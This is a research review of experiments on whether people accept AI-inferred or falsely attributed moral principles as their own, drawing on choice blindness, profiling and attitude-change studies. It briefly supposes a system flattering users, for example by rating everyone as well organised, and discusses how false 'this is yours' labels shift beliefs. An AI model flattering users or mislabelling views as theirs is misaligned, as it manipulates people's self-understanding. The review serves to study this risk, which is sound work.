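In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, Shang, Cutrell and colleagues (2026) counted how often people deferred to an AI's ratings of them. ASPECT profiles how someone communicates at work. The 20 participants, all from one organisation, first rated themselves on 92 statements, such as "I like to talk a lot." OpenAI's model o1 rated them on the same statements, using 90 days of their meeting transcripts and messages. Participants then saw both sets of ratings side by side, with the AI's reasons and quotations from their own conversations.

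The researchers grouped the statements into 23 traits and recorded 411 reactions. Participants agreed with the AI from the start in 141 of them and reached no clear decision in 55. In the 215 clear disagreements, participants defended their own rating 142 times, compromised 42 times, and adopted the AI's rating 31 times, so they moved towards the AI about a third of the time. These counts are approximate, and elsewhere the paper reports 99 compromises.

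Shang and colleagues think that many of these people were correcting a biased view of themselves. For example, one participant had said they did not often make others laugh, but changed their mind after seeing the evidence. But nobody saw a false profile, so we cannot tell from this study how many people would have moved towards one.

The results for one trait, structuredness, give some reason for doubt. The AI rated participants' speech and writing as more orderly than they did themselves, by an average of 1.39 points on a five-point scale. The average absolute error was also 1.39, so it rated practically everyone higher. Its ratings were also no higher for people who considered themselves more structured (the correlation was −0.16). Yet one participant concluded from the examples that they had been too harsh on themselves, and another wanted to raise their own rating. The AI may have been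 right, since several participants said that they polish messages before sending them. But a system that told everyone they were well organised could get the same reaction, much as Poškus's flattering profile did.

When ASPECT found no evidence of a trait such as anger, it also assumed by default that the person did not have it, and participants often agreed. Their agreement shows that people generally consider themselves calm at work, but it is weak evidence that the system had learned anything about them.

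The quotations did help people catch mistakes. One participant, who had hosted meetings, noticed that the system had attributed other people's remarks to them, in effect giving them a partly swapped profile. A principle-proposal system could likewise show Nora the judgments behind a principle. This would not always protect her, because a principle that doesn't fit her judgments overall can still cite a real one. For example, the reversal of her principle could cite the hidden diagnosis, the one case where it matches her judgment.

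In a second, blind part of the study, participants ranked three replies to each of ten work situations. They put the reply based on their ASPECT profile first 42.5% of the time, a generic reply 32.5% and a reply based on their self-ratings 25%. Random ranking would put each first about 33% of the time. One participant compared the replies to masks, saying a generic mask is fine but one moulded to the wrong face is deeply uncomfortable. If people feel the same about principles, they should reject a specific principle that doesn't fit them more readily than a generic one.

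### Pupils and their learning profiles

An earlier experiment did include a false profile. In *Evaluating the capability of large language models to personalize science texts*, Vaccaro, Friday and Zaghi (2024) had 23 pupils aged 11 to 13 make four choices, each between two versions of a science text. GPT-4 used each pupil's choices to write a short description of how the pupil liked to learn, along with an opposite description. The pupils then saw both without labels and picked the one that described them better.

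Fourteen of the 23 pupils picked their true profile, where guessing would give about 11 or 12. The result is consistent with guessing (p = 0.405), but with so few pupils it is also consistent with a success rate of nearly 80%, about what Wyman and Vyse's students achieved with personality profiles.

The "true" profiles may not have been very accurate either, since each was based on only four choices. Before the final question, the pupils made two more choices, each between a generic text and a rewritten one. GPT-4 had rewritten the texts to suit the true profile for 12 pupils and the opposite profile for the other 11. If the profiles were accurate, the first group should have preferred the rewritten texts and the second group the generic ones. The pupils chose as predicted in 29 of 46 choices, or 63%, where chance would give 50%. This is roughly equivalent to a low fit score on new cases.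 A pupil who did not recognise their "true" profile may therefore have been right that it did not describe them.

The rewritten texts may also have affected what the pupils recognised. Of the 12 pupils who had read texts for their true profile, nine picked that profile, compared with five of the 11 who had read texts for the opposite one. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that the texts influenced the choice, though the groups are so small that the difference could be chance. If the texts did influence it, a system that gives Nora advice based on a misfit principle could make that principle feel more like hers before she sees it. Researchers should therefore ask people about a principle before showing them anything that depends on it.

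### An experiment still to run

A brief search of recent preprints, up to early December 2026, found no study that gave people moral principles that did not fit their own case judgments and presented the principles as if a system had inferred them from those judgments. Bell and colleagues asked people to rate individual principles but did not present the principles as the raters' own.

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, a preprint from November 2026, describes a study of 121 people who filled in a short version of Schwartz's questionnaire. The researchers chose eight everyday dilemmas in which two opposing values favour different decisions. For each dilemma they generated four AI replies, one for each pairing of a decision with a value, so a reply can recommend what a participant would choose but for a reason she would reject. A misfit test could use this design to find out whether people accept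 a principle because they like its verdicts or because they share its reasons. In the study, however, the replies give advice and do not describe what the participant believes.

There is thus no direct estimate of how often people would endorse a moral principle that contradicts their judgments when a system presents it as their own. The 40% estimated for opposite answers on community can't be used instead, because it concerns values, is based on 20 people, and comes from a test that didn't tell participants the answers were theirs. To produce a direct estimate, Yun and colleagues' procedure would need three main changes: participants would judge moral cases as well as chat, the model would write one-sentence principles, and half of the participants would read that each principle came from their own judgments.

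## Do people defend reversed moral principles as their own, and does the change last?

In the closest experiment on moral principles, which did not involve AI, researchers in Sweden reversed principles that people had just rated, then presented the reversed versions as the originals. Their method relies on choice blindness, the failure to notice that one's recorded choice or answer has been replaced. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues introduced it in 2005 with photographs of faces. Participants pointed to the face they found more attractive of two, and the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the other photograph, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants objected at the time to only 13% of the swaps, and many gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

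### A questionnaire that reversed itself

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) applied the method to moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate twelve statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Of these people, 81 rated abstract principles and 79 rated concrete issues from the Swedish news, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor e-mail on a large scale to fight terrorism.

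The questionnaire was on a clipboard. On the first page, a lightly glued slip of paper carried some of the statements and covered reversed versions printed underneath. When participants folded that page over the back of the clipboard to reach the second page, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and came off the page. When they turned back, they found their own ratings next to the reversed statements.

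For example, one original principle was that an action can be morally permissible even if it might harm the innocent. Someone who had rated it 8 would now see an 8 beside the principle that such an action is not permissible.

The experimenters asked participants to read aloud and explain three of their answers, two of which had been reversed. They also summed up each answer ("so you do agree that...") to make clear what the rating meant. Afterwards they asked increasingly pointed questions about whether anything had seemed odd. They counted a reversal as corrected if the participant had objected at the time or said later that it had felt wrong.

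| Statements | Corrected at the time | Reported only afterwards | Total corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract principles | 33.8% | 10.6% | 44.4% |
| Concrete issues | 48.6% | 1.4% | 50.0% |

(The paper's text gives 8%, not 10.6%, for the principles that people reported only afterwards.)

People therefore accepted more than half of the reversed principles. Across both groups, 69% of people accepted at least one of their two reversals. They were more likely to correct a reversal if their original rating was strong, but they still missed 31.4% of the reversals of the most extreme ratings, where a 1 had in effect become a 9. People who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no more likely than others to correct a reversal.

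Ratings near the midpoint don't explain the result. Hall and colleagues excluded neutral ratings, and the accepted reversals moved a person's position by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale.

A better objection is that some of the reversals did not contradict the original answer. Another principle was that protecting citizens' personal integrity matters more than promoting their welfare, and its reversal put welfare first. Someone who thinks the two matter equally would disagree with both statements, and could accept "disagree" beside either without changing her mind. This is possible for three of the four principles. It is not possible for the fourth, about harming the innocent, but Hall and colleagues found no difference in correction rates between the individual principles.

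### Arguing for the other side

Hall and colleagues checked whether people who accepted a reversed answer drifted back to their original view while explaining it. They gave transcripts of the explanations to three judges, who estimated each speaker's position on the same nine-point scale without knowing the original ratings.

The judges' estimates correlated at 0.59 with the ratings for unaltered answers, and at 0.71 with the position implied by the reversal for accepted reversals. People thus argued for the reversed view about as clearly as for their real ones, and those with stronger original ratings argued more strongly for the opposite. Fifty-three percent of all participants argued unequivocally against their original view at least once.

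A system therefore could not reliably check whether a principle was Nora's by asking her to explain why she held it. She might give a fluent and sincere explanation for a principle she would have rejected ten minutes earlier.

### A recorded answer is harder to dispute than an inference

In the Swedish experiment, the false item looked like an answer the participant had given minutes earlier, on a sheet that had hardly left their hands. To reject it, participants had to conclude that they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale, and most of those who objected concluded this. A proposed principle is only a system's inference about a person, so if it doesn't fit Nora's judgments, she can reject it without admitting a mistake. People are therefore likely to accept ill-fitting principles less often than reversals of their recorded answers.

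An experiment in Argentina included both kinds of false feedback. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (2017), Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues altered people's answers to political questions shortly before the 2015 presidential run-off, then told them that their answers as a whole put them closer to the candidate they opposed. The online version attributed this conclusion to a complex algorithm and added terms such as "machine learning" to make it sound scientific.

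Online, people let 55% of the altered answers stand, but only 5% changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% in a control group whose answers were unaltered. In a face-to-face version with 56 people, nobody changed. Some of them explained that the questions had not touched on their real political beliefs. In other words, they accepted the false record and disputed what followed from it. (A vote also depends on much more than twelve answers, so it should be harder to shift than any one of them.)

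However, Nora may be more likely than people in a choice blindness experiment to accept a principle that does not fit her judgments. Those people have recently rated the statement in question and may remember their answer, while Nora has never rated the principle the system offers her, so she has no earlier answer to compare it with. The system can also claim to have found something in her that she had not noticed.

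In *Emulating Future Neurotechnology Using Magic*, Olson and Cyr (2022) led 59 people to believe that a sham brain-reading machine could reveal their deep-seated attitudes. It told them at random that they felt positively or negatively about charity. About 80% offered rationalisations for the feedback, and their stated attitudes shifted towards it. This is close to telling people that a randomly chosen principle is their own. But explaining the feedback is not quite the same as endorsing it, and people may trust a brain scan more than a chatbot. They may also find it hard to deny an attitude that is supposed to be hidden from them.

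The 55.6% acceptance rate for reversed principles is probably higher than the rate for inferred principles would be in a misfit test, but Olson and Cyr's result makes this uncertain.

The Argentine data, unlike the Swedish percentages, show how well people could tell their own answers from altered ones. When Rieznik and colleagues offered people the chance to change answers that were really theirs, people kept about 93% of them, compared with the 55% of altered answers they accepted. These rates give a d′ of about 1.35 and a c of about −0.80, meaning that people could tell the two apart fairly well but leaned heavily towards accepting whatever the screen showed. The researchers always placed the altered answers just past the midpoint of the scale, and more extreme reversals might have been easier to spot.

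### Swapped choices between chatbot answers

More recent evidence comes from the kind of task that AI companies use to collect training data. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better chatbot answer in each of 20 pairs. After four of these choices, the next page showed the rejected answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. People failed to point out 91% of the 200 swaps.

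The justifications suggest that this figure overstates how many people were deceived.

| What the justification reflected | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| The participant said that this was not the chosen answer | 9% |
| Details of the answer the participant had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Details of the swapped answer | 21% |
| Nothing specific, such as "Good response. I like it" | 35.5% |

In about a third of cases, people kept giving reasons for their original choice even though another answer was on the screen. In one example, a participant praised the details about Columbus's plans, which appeared only in the answer they had first picked. These people didn't object, but they had not adopted the swapped answer either. Only 21% of the justifications clearly defended it. (Language models did most of the sorting, and the line between these categories is not always sharp.)

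Participants were comparing unfamiliar texts, on subjects such as why Lucifer is called the morning star, rather than making moral judgments, and many probably had no strong preference. Their choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time. People should find it easier to notice a reversal of something they care about, and the Swedish participants did correct far more reversals.

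Wu's method of sorting explanations would be useful in a misfit test. Suppose Nora accepts the principle that a kind lie is wrong, and explains her answer by saying "of course you should spare people's feelings when you can". Her "yes" counts as endorsing the misfit principle, but her reason supports the principle she started with, which researchers would miss if they recorded only the "yes".

### Do accepted reversals last?

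Hall and colleagues debriefed people immediately, so their experiment cannot show how long people would keep a reversed moral principle. Studies of other kinds of judgment have measured how long such reversals last, with mixed results.

For preferences between faces, the effect faded. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) had people in Singapore rate each face separately about six minutes after the choices. When people had only made a choice, they rated the chosen face 0.68 standard deviations more attractive than the rejected one. The gap was 0.38 when the researchers had swapped the faces, so people had moved towards the face they believed they had picked. Among the 25 people who rated the faces again about two weeks later, the two gaps were nearly equal, at 0.54 and 0.55.

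Memories can change too, at least within a single session. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, Stille, Norin and Sikström (2017) showed 54 people a film of a kidnapping and then altered some of their answers about it. Most of those who accepted an altered answer later remembered the event that way, while few in the control condition changed their account. Stille and colleagues also describe an earlier eyewitness study that found no effect after 24 hours, but its witnesses had accepted at most 6% of the alterations, so few alterations could have had a lasting effect.

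The best evidence concerns political attitudes, which are closer to moral principles. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments, with 140 and 232 people, in which participants marked their agreement with policy statements on a tablet. The software then moved two of the answers to the opposite side of the scale. Participants could press a button to change any answer but accepted about half of the reversals. They rated the same statements again on paper a few minutes later and about a week later. The table shows how often their new rating was on the opposite side from their original one.

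| | Experiment 1, minutes later | Experiment 1, a week later | Experiment 2, minutes later | Experiment 2, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed and accepted | 73% | 41% | 67% | 47% |
| Reversed and corrected | 10% | 10% | 6% | 8% |
| Not reversed | 11% | 12% | 13% | 17% |

The contrast between 41% and 12% exaggerates the effect. People were less confident about the answers whose reversal they accepted, and some of those opinions might have changed anyway. The software chose which answers to reverse at random, but people did not accept reversals at random, so it is fairer to count all the reversed answers, including the ones people corrected. By that count, about 26% of reversed answers were on the opposite side a week later in the first experiment, compared with 12% of untouched ones. In the second experiment, the figures were 27% and 17%. A single false display therefore moved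 an extra 10 to 14 answers in a hundred to the opposite side, even though nobody had given the participants an argument for the new position.

Strandberg and colleagues asked half of their participants only to confirm each displayed answer and the other half also to explain it with their own arguments. A week later, attitudes on the accepted reversals had shifted by about 10 points out of 100 in those who only confirmed them and about 20 points in those who also explained them. Longer explanations did not produce larger shifts. Researchers who asked Nora for her reasons would learn more about her "yes", but they might also strengthen the misfit they had introduced.

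The follow-ups used the same statements, so participants may have repeated an answer they remembered seeing without coming to believe it more broadly. Olson and Cyr found that random feedback about charity changed people's stated attitudes but not how much they donated. A misfit test could check for a broader change by asking people to judge new cases a week later. If Nora accepted the stern principle and then began to condemn kind lies she would once have excused, the principle would have changed how she judges.

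The political findings have also replicated only in part. In an earlier Swedish study, *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall, Strandberg and colleagues altered participants' answers on issues that divided the two main coalitions. Participants detected no more than 22% of the changes, and some shifted their voting intentions. Rieznik and colleagues found that people in Argentina also missed many altered answers, though they detected 40% face to face and 45% online. The Argentine study did not reproduce the shift in voting intentions, even with more than 3,000 people online.

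How the new position is described may also matter. *Depolarizing American voters* reports that false feedback made people see themselves as more open to the rival candidate, at least momentarily. The paper notes that the results might have been different if the feedback had called them "wishy-washy" instead of open-minded.

### Did people notice and say nothing?

All these detection rates depend on people speaking up. Someone who notices a false answer may stay silent out of politeness, because they blame themselves, or because they assume it is part of the experiment. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, argue that such silence explains much of the effect.

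In one study, 41 people chose between pairs of photographs and explained some of their choices, with eight of the photographs swapped. Participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time. When they saw all the pairs again afterwards, they picked out 84% of the swaps and 83% of those they had not reported at the time. They wrongly picked out only about 3% of the untouched pairs. Their pupils, which widen with surprise, widened more at swapped photographs than at untouched ones, even when they said nothing. As many as 33 of the 41 (80.5%) may have noticed a swap without reporting it.

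Ten people never reported a swap while the experiment was running, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Many of the others blamed a wrong key press or a computer error.

This is strong evidence that people can notice a swap without reporting it, but it applies less well to the reversed moral principles. Half of the photographs that participants had to explain were swaps, and participants looked at each one for five seconds before speaking. A reversed sentence may also be harder to spot than a different picture. After showing their participants how the trick worked, Hall and colleagues asked them directly whether they had suspected anything. This raised the correction rate for principles by only about 11 points, even though admitting to a suspicion would have been less embarrassing than denying one.

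Reports made afterwards can also be unreliable. When Taya and colleagues told people that some participants had seen swapped faces, 81% said they were in that group, although only 37.5% had reported a swap at the time. Taya and colleagues caution that some of these later reports may be guesses.

The lasting shifts are a further reason to think that many people believed the reversed answers were their own. Someone who knew that an answer wasn't theirs but said nothing would have little reason to repeat it a week later. Arguing for the answer might still have persuaded them, since older experiments found that people move towards a position they argue for even when they know it isn't theirs. But Strandberg and colleagues also found a shift in people who confirmed the answer without arguing for it.

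People who let an altered answer stand can still feel slightly uneasy about it. Rieznik and colleagues asked people how confident they were in each displayed answer. Confidence averaged 74 out of 100 for altered answers that people let stand, compared with 80 for unaltered answers of similar strength.

If silent doubt is common, a misfit test will count some people as endorsing principles that they privately reject. Their "yes" is still poor evidence of fit, because a real system would record it in the same way as a sincere one. These people may need only an easy way to voice their doubt, such as a button labelled "This isn't mine", but that wouldn't help those who sincerely believe the principle is theirs. To estimate the size of each group, researchers can reveal at the end that some principles were misfits and ask participants to pick them out, with a few true principles mixed in to catch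 guessing.

### What researchers owe the people they deceive

A misfit test with attribution usually requires researchers to lie to participants about where a principle came from. The American Psychological Association's ethics code permits deception only if the study's value justifies it and no effective honest method is feasible. Researchers must explain the deception to participants as early as they can, preferably as soon as each person finishes taking part, and let them withdraw their data.

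In the choice blindness studies, Strandberg and colleagues told participants at the start that they could leave at any time and have their data erased. They revealed the trick after the last session and only then asked for permission to use the data. They also telephoned those who had missed the final session. Revealing the trick earlier would have made it impossible to measure lasting change, but the delay left people with false beliefs about their own politics for a week.

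Online studies make it harder to debrief everyone. In the Argentine web experiment, 33% of the group with altered answers, roughly 1,200 people, left before the debriefing. Some of them had probably seen the altered answers by then, days before an election.

An explanation does not always undo a false belief, either. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) asked people to tell genuine suicide notes from invented ones, gave them false scores, and then told them the scores had been assigned at random. People who had received high scores still rated their own ability more highly than those who had received low ones, possibly because they had already found reasons for their supposed success or failure and still believed those reasons. In a second experiment, the effect largely disappeared when the researchers also described this tendency and warned participants that it might affect them.

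The same could happen with a moral principle, particularly after people have argued for it. Strandberg and colleagues took no measurements after debriefing, so we don't know whether it reversed the shifts they found. A misfit test has an advantage over the suicide-note experiment because researchers can show the participant her original judgments. They could tell Nora that they had reversed the principle, go through the cases where it contradicts her judgments, and warn her that it might still feel like her own. To test whether this works, they could randomly assign people to this debriefing or a shorter one, then ask both groups about the principle a week later.

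### Warning people about decoys

Researchers could avoid the lie by telling everyone at the start that some of the principles are decoys. This would respect participants' choice about whether to take part and leave them with fewer false beliefs to correct.

However, the warning changes what the test measures. A real system does not tell users that some of its proposals are deliberately wrong. People who expect decoys will look for them, so they will probably accept fewer principles that don't fit their judgments, and perhaps fewer that do. The claim "This comes from your own answers" is also less persuasive when people know it may be false, so the test could no longer measure suggestibility properly.

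The test would still have some use with a warning, because people on their guard still make mistakes. Of the twelve participants in Taya and colleagues' experiment who reported a swapped face, seven failed to report a later swap. If people accept many principles that do not fit their judgments despite a warning, they would presumably accept at least as many without one, but if they reject nearly all of them, the result would be little evidence about ordinary users.

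As a compromise, researchers can tell people beforehand that some information in the study may be inaccurate, without saying which, and explain the rest at the end. They can also give the specific warning to a random half of the participants. If the warning helped people tell accurate statements from inaccurate ones, developers could put a similar message in the real product, such as "Some of these may be wrong. Which ones don't sound like you?"

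Researchers could also use the system's own mistakes. Some principles that it infers from Nora's judgments will fit her judgments on new cases badly, and researchers can truthfully tell her that the system derived them from her answers. They should still explain afterwards which principles fitted poorly. But these misfits will rarely be as stark as a reversal, and researchers cannot assign them at random.

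## When is accepting a misfit principle not a mistake?

A misfit test uses Nora's case judgments as the standard. She excused most of the kind lies and broken promises in her cases. If she then accepts the stern principle, that a lie or a broken promise is wrong even when it would spare someone else pain or harm, researchers count her yes as an error. But she might accept the principle and conclude that she had been too lenient. She would then really hold the principle, and the error would be in her earlier judgments.

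If Nora has changed her mind for good reasons, researchers can't call her suggestible or bad at recognising her own views. But that doesn't make her yes any better as evidence that a system has described her correctly. The label "your principle" was false when she read it, even if she came to believe the principle afterwards.

### Why revision runs both ways

Philosophers who use reflective equilibrium may revise either a principle or a case judgment when the two conflict. Lerner and Leslie (2013), in *Generics, Generalism, and Reflective Equilibrium*, collect several accounts of when to revise each. Nelson Goodman, writing about inductive reasoning in 1954, thought we should change a rule when we can't accept an inference it supports, and drop an inference when it breaks a rule we won't change. In 1951, Rawls allowed that a principle can be reasonable even if it doesn't account for some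 considered judgments, so long as people feel that the mistake lies in those judgments. Norman Daniels, who developed the wide form of reflective equilibrium, suggested in 1979 that we give up a general theory only if that is easier than accepting the particular judgment that follows from it.

All three accounts depend on which belief a person is less willing to give up. As Brophy explains, wide reflective equilibrium also includes background theories, such as theories about psychology or how societies work, which need evidence of their own. Research on framing effects might lead someone to distrust a judgment about a case, and a theory of autonomy might strengthen a principle. In Brophy's example, Rawls rejects the seemingly plausible principle that whatever the majority wants is just, because it conflicts with the judgment that everyone has a right to freedom of conscience.

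Peter Singer expects judgments about particular cases to be rejected when they conflict with moral principles. In a 1974 passage that Lerner and Leslie quote, he suspects that these judgments come from discarded religions, warped views of sex and customs that groups once needed to survive. He would rather start again from principles that are as close to self-evident as possible.

The number of judgments Nora would have to revise depends on the principle. The stern principle matches only one of the six original judgments it covers, so she would have to give up the other five. She might easily decide that the lie about the scarf was wrong, but she would also have to condemn the woman who misleads a violent man about where his former wife lives, and the teacher who breaks a promise of secrecy to help a beaten pupil. The swapped principle, "A lie is wrong, whatever the reason for it", would require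 her to give up only three judgments. Revision is therefore a more plausible explanation when people accept mild misfits than when they accept exact reversals.

### Why particular judgments may deserve more trust

Lerner and Leslie disagree with Singer. They think people should normally keep their judgment about a case when it clashes with a principle, because a universal principle can seem true when people confuse it with a generic, a statement that can be true despite exceptions. "Ducks lay eggs" is a true generic even though male ducks don't lay eggs, but "All ducks lay eggs" is false. In experiments by Leslie, Khemlani and Glucksberg (2011), adults accepted statements like "All tigers have stripes" 78% of the time and statements like "All lions have manes" 51% of the time.

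Ignorance does not explain this. In another of the experiments, people judged the statements and then were tested on the facts. On 40% of trials, they accepted a statement like the one about lions and then answered that only one sex has the feature. When the test came first, the figure fell to 19%.

Lerner and Leslie expect the same error in morality. Someone who agrees that lying is always wrong may be responding to the looser claim that lying is wrong, which allows exceptions such as lying to a would-be murderer. These experiments concern animals and everyday objects. Lerner and Leslie extend the findings to morality by arguing that people think an act is wrong because of the kind of act it is, much as they think a lion has a mane because of the kind of animal it is. If the argument is right, Nora may not have revised her view when she said yes to a stern principle, particularly if she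 clicked quickly. In other experiments that Lerner and Leslie describe, people accepted more false universal statements under time pressure.

The argument supports only a default, since people can have independent reasons to doubt a judgment about a case. Psychologists have found some.

### How loosely principles and judgments fit together

People's moral principles can fail to match their judgments about cases even when nobody has misled them. In *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment* (Cushman, Young and Hauser, 2006), 332 visitors to a website rated harmful acts and omissions on a scale from forbidden to obligatory. The scenarios came in 18 pairs, and the two scenarios in each pair differed in one respect. In one scenario, someone drops a man in front of a runaway boxcar to stop it, and he dies. In the scenario paired with it, someone diverts the boxcar and the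 man dies as a side effect.

The 18 pairs of scenarios tested three principles, and average ratings clearly followed the relevant principle in 17 pairs. The researchers then picked pairs on which a participant's own ratings had followed the principle, showed the participant the two scenarios side by side, and asked for an explanation. They analysed 526 explanations.

| Principle | Gave a reason that could account for the ratings | Was unsure how to explain them | Saw no moral difference after all |
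|---|---|---|---|
| Harm by action is worse than harm by omission | 81% | 5% | 2% |
| Harm as a means is worse than harm as a side effect | 32% | 22% | 17% |
| Harm with physical contact is worse than harm without it | 60% | 4% | 13% |

The last row includes people who had good grounds to accept a misfit. Suppose a system proposes "It makes no moral difference whether you touch the person you harm" to someone who judged pushing a man more harshly than dropping him with a lever. The principle contradicts those judgments, but some people would accept it and decide that their judgments were wrong. One participant wrote of having been "fooled" because pulling a line seemed more passive than pushing a man. Such people would also reject the fitting principle, that contact makes harm worse. A misfit test would score them as poor at telling fitting principles from misfits, when they had actually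 reconsidered their judgments.

The figures for the second principle may understate people's self-knowledge. Cushman and colleagues asked people to produce a principle, but in a misfit test people only have to recognise one, which seems to be easier. When Cushman and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel later put the same principle to academics outside philosophy, more than half endorsed it.

The principles people endorse only weakly predict their verdicts on cases. For *The Role of Moral Commitments in Moral Judgment* (2009), Lombrozo asked 336 people, mostly students at Berkeley, whether lying is never permissible, permissible when it does more good than harm, or obligatory when it does more good than harm. Five similar questions covered murder, torture, stealing, assassination and forced sterilisation. Participants also judged one or both of two dilemmas in which a runaway train is heading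 for five people. In Switch, someone can divert the train towards one person. In Push, someone can save the five by shoving a large man into the train's path.

People who favoured weighing consequences were more willing to allow both acts, but the correlations were only 0.17 to 0.36. Even the highest accounts for about 13% of the variation in ratings. A near-perfect match was unlikely because the principles mostly concerned other acts and the questionnaire was only moderately reliable. Still, these people had chosen their principles without a system telling them what they believed. Researchers should therefore measure how well freely chosen principles fit people's judgments before treating every accepted misfit as a sign of suggestibility.

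Lombrozo showed some participants the two dilemmas together and others only one. Among the half who leaned more towards consequences, ratings of the two dilemmas were closer when people saw both than when they saw only one, but this was not true of the other half. One interpretation is that principles affect judgments mainly when people compare cases.

### When the order of the cases changes the principle

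If judgments shape principles, anything that distorts the judgments can distort the principles. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave professional philosophers and others several dilemmas in different orders. People who saw Push before Switch tended to rate the two acts the same, compared with only about half of those who saw Switch first. At the end, the researchers asked whether using one person's death as a means to save several is morally better than, worse than or the same as causing it as a side effect. Under the doctrine of double effect, which every trained philosopher is likely to know, using the death as a means is worse.

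Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine when they saw Switch first, compared with 46% when they saw Push first. When the order of a second pair of cases favoured the same side as the first, the figures were 70% and 28%. All of them had seen the same cases before they judged the doctrine, so the order gave them no new reason to accept or reject it.

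This result calls for caution because it did not replicate. In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with other graduate degrees. Among the philosophers, 59% endorsed the doctrine after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing it second. However, the new study used somewhat different cases, asked half the participants to reflect, and had too few participants under the original conditions for a direct comparison.

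The effect on case judgments did replicate. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with a midpoint of 4, people's average rating for diverting the boxcar was 3.2 (somewhat good) when they saw that case first and 4.2 (slightly bad) when they saw it second. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion were no less affected, and a compulsory pause for reflection didn't reduce the effect. Nora might also have answered differently if she had read her cases in another order, which would have changed her fit scores.

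### One case against a principle

A single case can also change how people rate a principle. *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (Horne, Powell and Hummel, 2015) used the principle that in life-or-death situations one should "always take whatever means necessary to save the most lives". Most people agree with this principle, but most also think it wrong to kill a patient and use the organs to save five others, which the principle seems to require.

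In the first experiment, 195 people judged a series of stories. A random half of the people read the transplant case last. Everyone then rated the principle on a slider, among several unrelated statements. Those who had just read the transplant case agreed with the principle less, by 0.79 standard deviations. Among the 67 people who came back about six hours later, the two groups still differed by 0.59 standard deviations.

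A second experiment found the same. A randomly chosen person from the comparison group gave the principle a higher rating than someone from the transplant group about 82% of the time at first and 80% six hours later, where 50% would mean no difference. Some participants rated the principle only after the delay, and for them the figure was 67%. They had apparently reconsidered it without anyone asking. (About two thirds of participants in each experiment did not return, though their first ratings were not reliably different.)

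Horne and colleagues interpret this as people revising a belief to make it consistent with a judgment. They also mention that people may have first read "whatever means necessary" without thinking of killing an innocent person. If so, they learned from the transplant case what the sentence meant, and their moral views may not have changed. The same doubt applies to Nora's yes.

### Five reasons for accepting a misfit

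Nora could accept the stern principle for any of these reasons.

1. **Revision.** She thinks about the scarf and the dying father and decides that people deserve the truth even when it hurts.
2. **Noisy judgments.** She has always disapproved of kind lies, but she answered some cases carelessly or the order of the cases influenced her.
3. **A different reading.** She takes the principle to mean that such lies are usually wrong, and it never occurs to her that it covers the violent man.
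4. **Other cases.** She is thinking of doctors who deceive patients and officials who deceive the public. The principle fits her views about them, but her sample contained only one such case, the hidden diagnosis.
5. **Suggestion.** She accepts it because the label says that it came from her answers.

Only the last is the failing that a misfit test with attribution is meant to detect. The third and fourth could explain why a participant in Yun and colleagues' study gave top ratings to two opposite answers.

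Noise alone is unlikely to make a fitting principle look like a severe misfit. Suppose Nora's settled view agrees with a principle on all eight of the new cases it covers, but each recorded judgment has a 20% chance of being the opposite of that view. The principle would score four out of eight or lower about 6% of the time, and one out of eight or lower, as the stern principle does, less than once in ten thousand times. These figures assume that the errors are independent, but an unlucky order of cases could shift several judgments together. Rehren (2020) compared the stability of different kinds of moral judgment over time and found that changes were hard to explain by people changing their minds for reasons, so researchers shouldn't assume that every changed verdict is a revision.

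### Follow-up questions that separate the reasons

Once Nora has accepted the principle, researchers can give her new cases and ask for her own verdicts before asking what the principle implies. If the principle still matches only about one verdict in eight, she hasn't changed how she judges. If it now matches six or seven, she may have revised her view, though the false label could have caused the change. Her answers about what the principle implies will show whether she reads it differently than the researchers do. Adding cases about doctors and officials will show whether she had them in mind when she accepted it.

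The researchers can then show her the earlier judgments that conflict with the principle and ask again whether she holds it. The experiments on lions and transplants suggest that many people will withdraw their agreement once they see an exception. The exceptions shown should be to the principle being tested, because reminders about lions and ducks made people more likely to accept "All tigers have stripes", and errors on such statements rose from 70% to 90% of trials. A comparison group should answer the question twice without seeing the conflicts, since being asked again can itself suggest that the first answer was wrong.

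For each conflict, researchers can also ask Nora which side she would give up. Goodman and Daniels had this comparison in mind, but she needs more than two options. She should be able to change the judgment, drop the principle, add an exception, or deny that there is a conflict. Suppose she now condemns the lies about the scarf and the family shop, but stands by her verdicts on the violent man, the injured cyclist and the beaten pupil. She adds an exception for cases where someone's safety is at stake. The amended principle fits all six of her judgments, including the two she revised. She has learned from some of the conflicts and amended the principle to resolve the others, which a simple yes to the principle would not show.

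A later retest helps to separate revision from noise. Researchers can ask Nora and others who saw the principle to judge the original cases again after a week, and compare them with people who judge the same cases twice without seeing any principle. Noise should produce about as many changes in both groups, while revision should move the judgments of Nora's group towards the principle. Even a lasting change does not prove revision, because people in Strandberg and colleagues' experiments often kept political positions they had acquired from a false display.

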